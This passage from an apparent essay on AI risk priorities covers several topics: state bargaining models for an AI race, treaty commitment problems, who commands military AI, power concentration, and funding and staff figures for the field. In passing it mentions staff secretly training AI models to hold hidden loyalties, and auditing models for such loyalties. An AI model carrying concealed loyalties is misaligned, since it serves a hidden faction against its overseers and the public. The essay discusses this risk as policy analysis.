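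That preference depends on how much more a state values a larger share. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so that a quarter of the world's resources is worth half as much as all of them. A 50% chance of everything is then worth the same as a guaranteed 25%. Under this assumption, a state with probability *p* of winning everything should accept any guaranteed share above *p*².

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least its rival would accept | Left to bargain over |
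|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The room for a deal shrinks as the winner becomes clearer, and it disappears once the race is over. The states can reach a deal even if they are unequally matched, but they need to roughly agree on each side's chances of winning. If each believed it had an 80% chance of winning, each would demand at least 64%, so no division could satisfy both.

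The square root may also be the wrong assumption. A government that cared more about being first than about what it could buy might value half the world's power at much less than half the value of all of it. It would then prefer the gamble, though it might still accept a deal to avoid the cost and danger of the race.

Even a deal that both sides want faces the commitment problem, because the winner could refuse to share. Suppose two states have equal chances of winning and agree to an even split, but think there is only a 20% chance that the winner will keep its word. The agreement then gives them a fifth of the benefit of a reliable one. A weaker state could end up worse off than with no agreement if it slowed its own project or gave up its chance to interfere in return for the promise.

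In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that a treaty between the United States and China on superintelligence is possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the two countries could make such an agreement binding "in principle at least", and they hope that AI will eventually help to verify and enforce treaties. But an enforcement method would be too late if it arrived after the winner was clear, so negotiators would need one that works with existing technology. For example, third parties could hold assets, which might also be part of demonstrating restraint.

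The same reasoning applies within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once it became clear who stood to gain that control, those people would resist restrictions. Domestic agreements have an advantage over treaties because courts and police can enforce them. That advantage lasts only while the police and army obey the courts.

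A legislature could therefore decide, before the army buys military AI, whose orders it should follow. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the case of an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president, when the two may conflict. Someone has to decide in advance what the AI should do in a conflict, and how sure it must be before it refuses an order. Such a rule, like other schemes that put the law first, changes whom the AI obeys. Parties would find it much easier to agree on one while each can imagine losing the next election.

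### The case for each priority

Misuse most deserves direct work. The threat is close enough for people to see what to build, and physical protection helps as soon as it is in place. The strongest objection is that much of this work will happen anyway. Software companies lose customers if criminals break into their products, and governments already fund biosecurity. So an additional person or donor will achieve more by helping those the market serves poorly, such as volunteer maintainers, small hospitals, and schools that need air filters, than by supporting another project to find flaws in popular software.

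Work on preventing war has the earliest deadline in the invented example, since the treaty had to start before the patching. It could be useful even if no state came close to a decisive advantage, since a reliable line of communication between two governments would still help in a crisis over Taiwan. One objection is that a handful of leaders make the crucial decisions and most outsiders cannot influence them. Researchers can still prepare inspection methods and draft terms for officials to use if a crisis makes them willing to negotiate. That work may go unused if leaders don't change their minds, but it takes few resources compared with what a war would destroy.

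*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes an unusually strong case for working to prevent entrenchment. It ranks concentration of power through AI among the world's most pressing problems because it could leave almost everybody without political influence, and those who gained power could use AI to keep it. Powerful people have reasons to help prevent this, since most of them would lose out to whichever rival won. Some countermeasures also look practical, including auditing AI models for hidden loyalties and tightening security inside AI companies so that staff can't secretly train models to serve their own interests.

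80,000 Hours also sets out five objections. Concentrated power might reduce other risks from AI, the future might go well even if power is concentrated, power might stay distributed by default, the forces behind concentration might be too strong to stop, and attempts to stop it could backfire. The last objection is the most serious for anyone choosing what to do now. A law meant to keep AI out of a president's hands could give a company too much power, and a law meant to restrain the company could give the president too much. The organisation therefore advises most people to keep the risk in mind without working on it directly, though it says direct work may be the best option for people well placed to do it.

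This advice fits the timing arguments. Some decisions about entrenchment come early, including who commands military AI and whether courts have AI as good as the executive's. These decisions deserve direct work now from people who understand the institutions involved, but designing a constitution for a world with one dominant state can wait.

Other measures would help against all three dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend AI tools that check claims in real time, forecast events and keep politicians informed, because leaders who understand their situation should make fewer mistakes of every kind. Such tools might also help with unforeseen problems. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes an independent organisation to test the character of AI systems, including whether they are honest and refuse requests appropriately. In its summary of MacAskill and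 Moorhouse's paper, Forethought warns that being a "single-issue voter on AI" is probably a mistake.

In the survival model, a measure that cut each of the three dangers by one percentage point would add about 2.5 points. A measure aimed only at entrenchment would have to cut it by 2.9 points to do as well. A general measure can therefore be worth more than a specialised one even if its effect on each danger is modest.

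But their effects are hard to measure, and a better tool may help the wrong people. An AI that finds agreements between governments could also help plotters to coordinate, and *Which questions can't we punt* lists this as an open problem. A forecasting tool could help a general predict when a coup would succeed. General tools are much more valuable when legislatures, courts, journalists and opposition parties can use them than when only the executive can. Broad access to AI advice is therefore a better priority than better advice alone, as long as it excludes dangerous knowledge such as how to make a biological weapon.

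### Where money and staff go now

Nobody appears to have published figures on how current work is split among misuse, war and entrenchment. The available figures use other categories and cover only part of the field.

The most detailed funding figures come from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which classifies the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund, recommended for grants that year. Of about $34.2 million, roughly $29.4 million (86%) went to work on AI and $2.6 million (7%) to biosecurity. Other global catastrophic risks, a category that would include nuclear war, received about $160,000, or less than 0.5%. The analyst had the impression that nuclear risk was more prominent in earlier years.

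These are estimates, because the analyst judged each organisation from its website and some do several kinds of work. The AI category also combines alignment, misuse, diplomacy and concentration of power, so readers cannot tell from it how much went to each.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also provides only a small part of the funding for work on AI risks. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving reported giving around $1 billion across all causes in 2025, but it does not publish all its grants for AI safety. Companies and governments spend heavily on countering misuse too. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits through Project Glasswing, almost three times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total. This spending supports the objection that much of the work on cyber misuse will happen without additional donors.

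Estimates of staff numbers are even rougher. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* says that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and tens on each of many other risks. *Extreme power concentration* says that a few dozen people work on the AI-driven form of that risk, and even fewer do so full time. Many more people in courts, universities and campaign groups work to limit power in general, and some of their work would help with this risk too.

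If the two problems were equally important and equally easy to make progress on, and each doubling of staff produced the same benefit, one more person would achieve 20 times as much in a group of 50 as in a group of 1,000. Preventing an automated coup is probably harder than testing an AI system, since researchers know far less about how to do it. But work on entrenchment could be several times harder and still be the better choice for a newcomer with suitable skills.

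Course setting, which Ord recommended doing early, has also become a smaller share of the work. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history of the field, finds that foundations and strategy made up 67% of its recorded events between 2005 and 2013 but only 6% by 2024 to 2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. Ord expected a shift towards direct work as the danger came closer, and the field has grown so much that the amount of strategic work may not have fallen. But if technical researchers succeeded in making AI obedient, many of them would need other work, and they would have to choose between dangers that only a few dozen people had studied closely.
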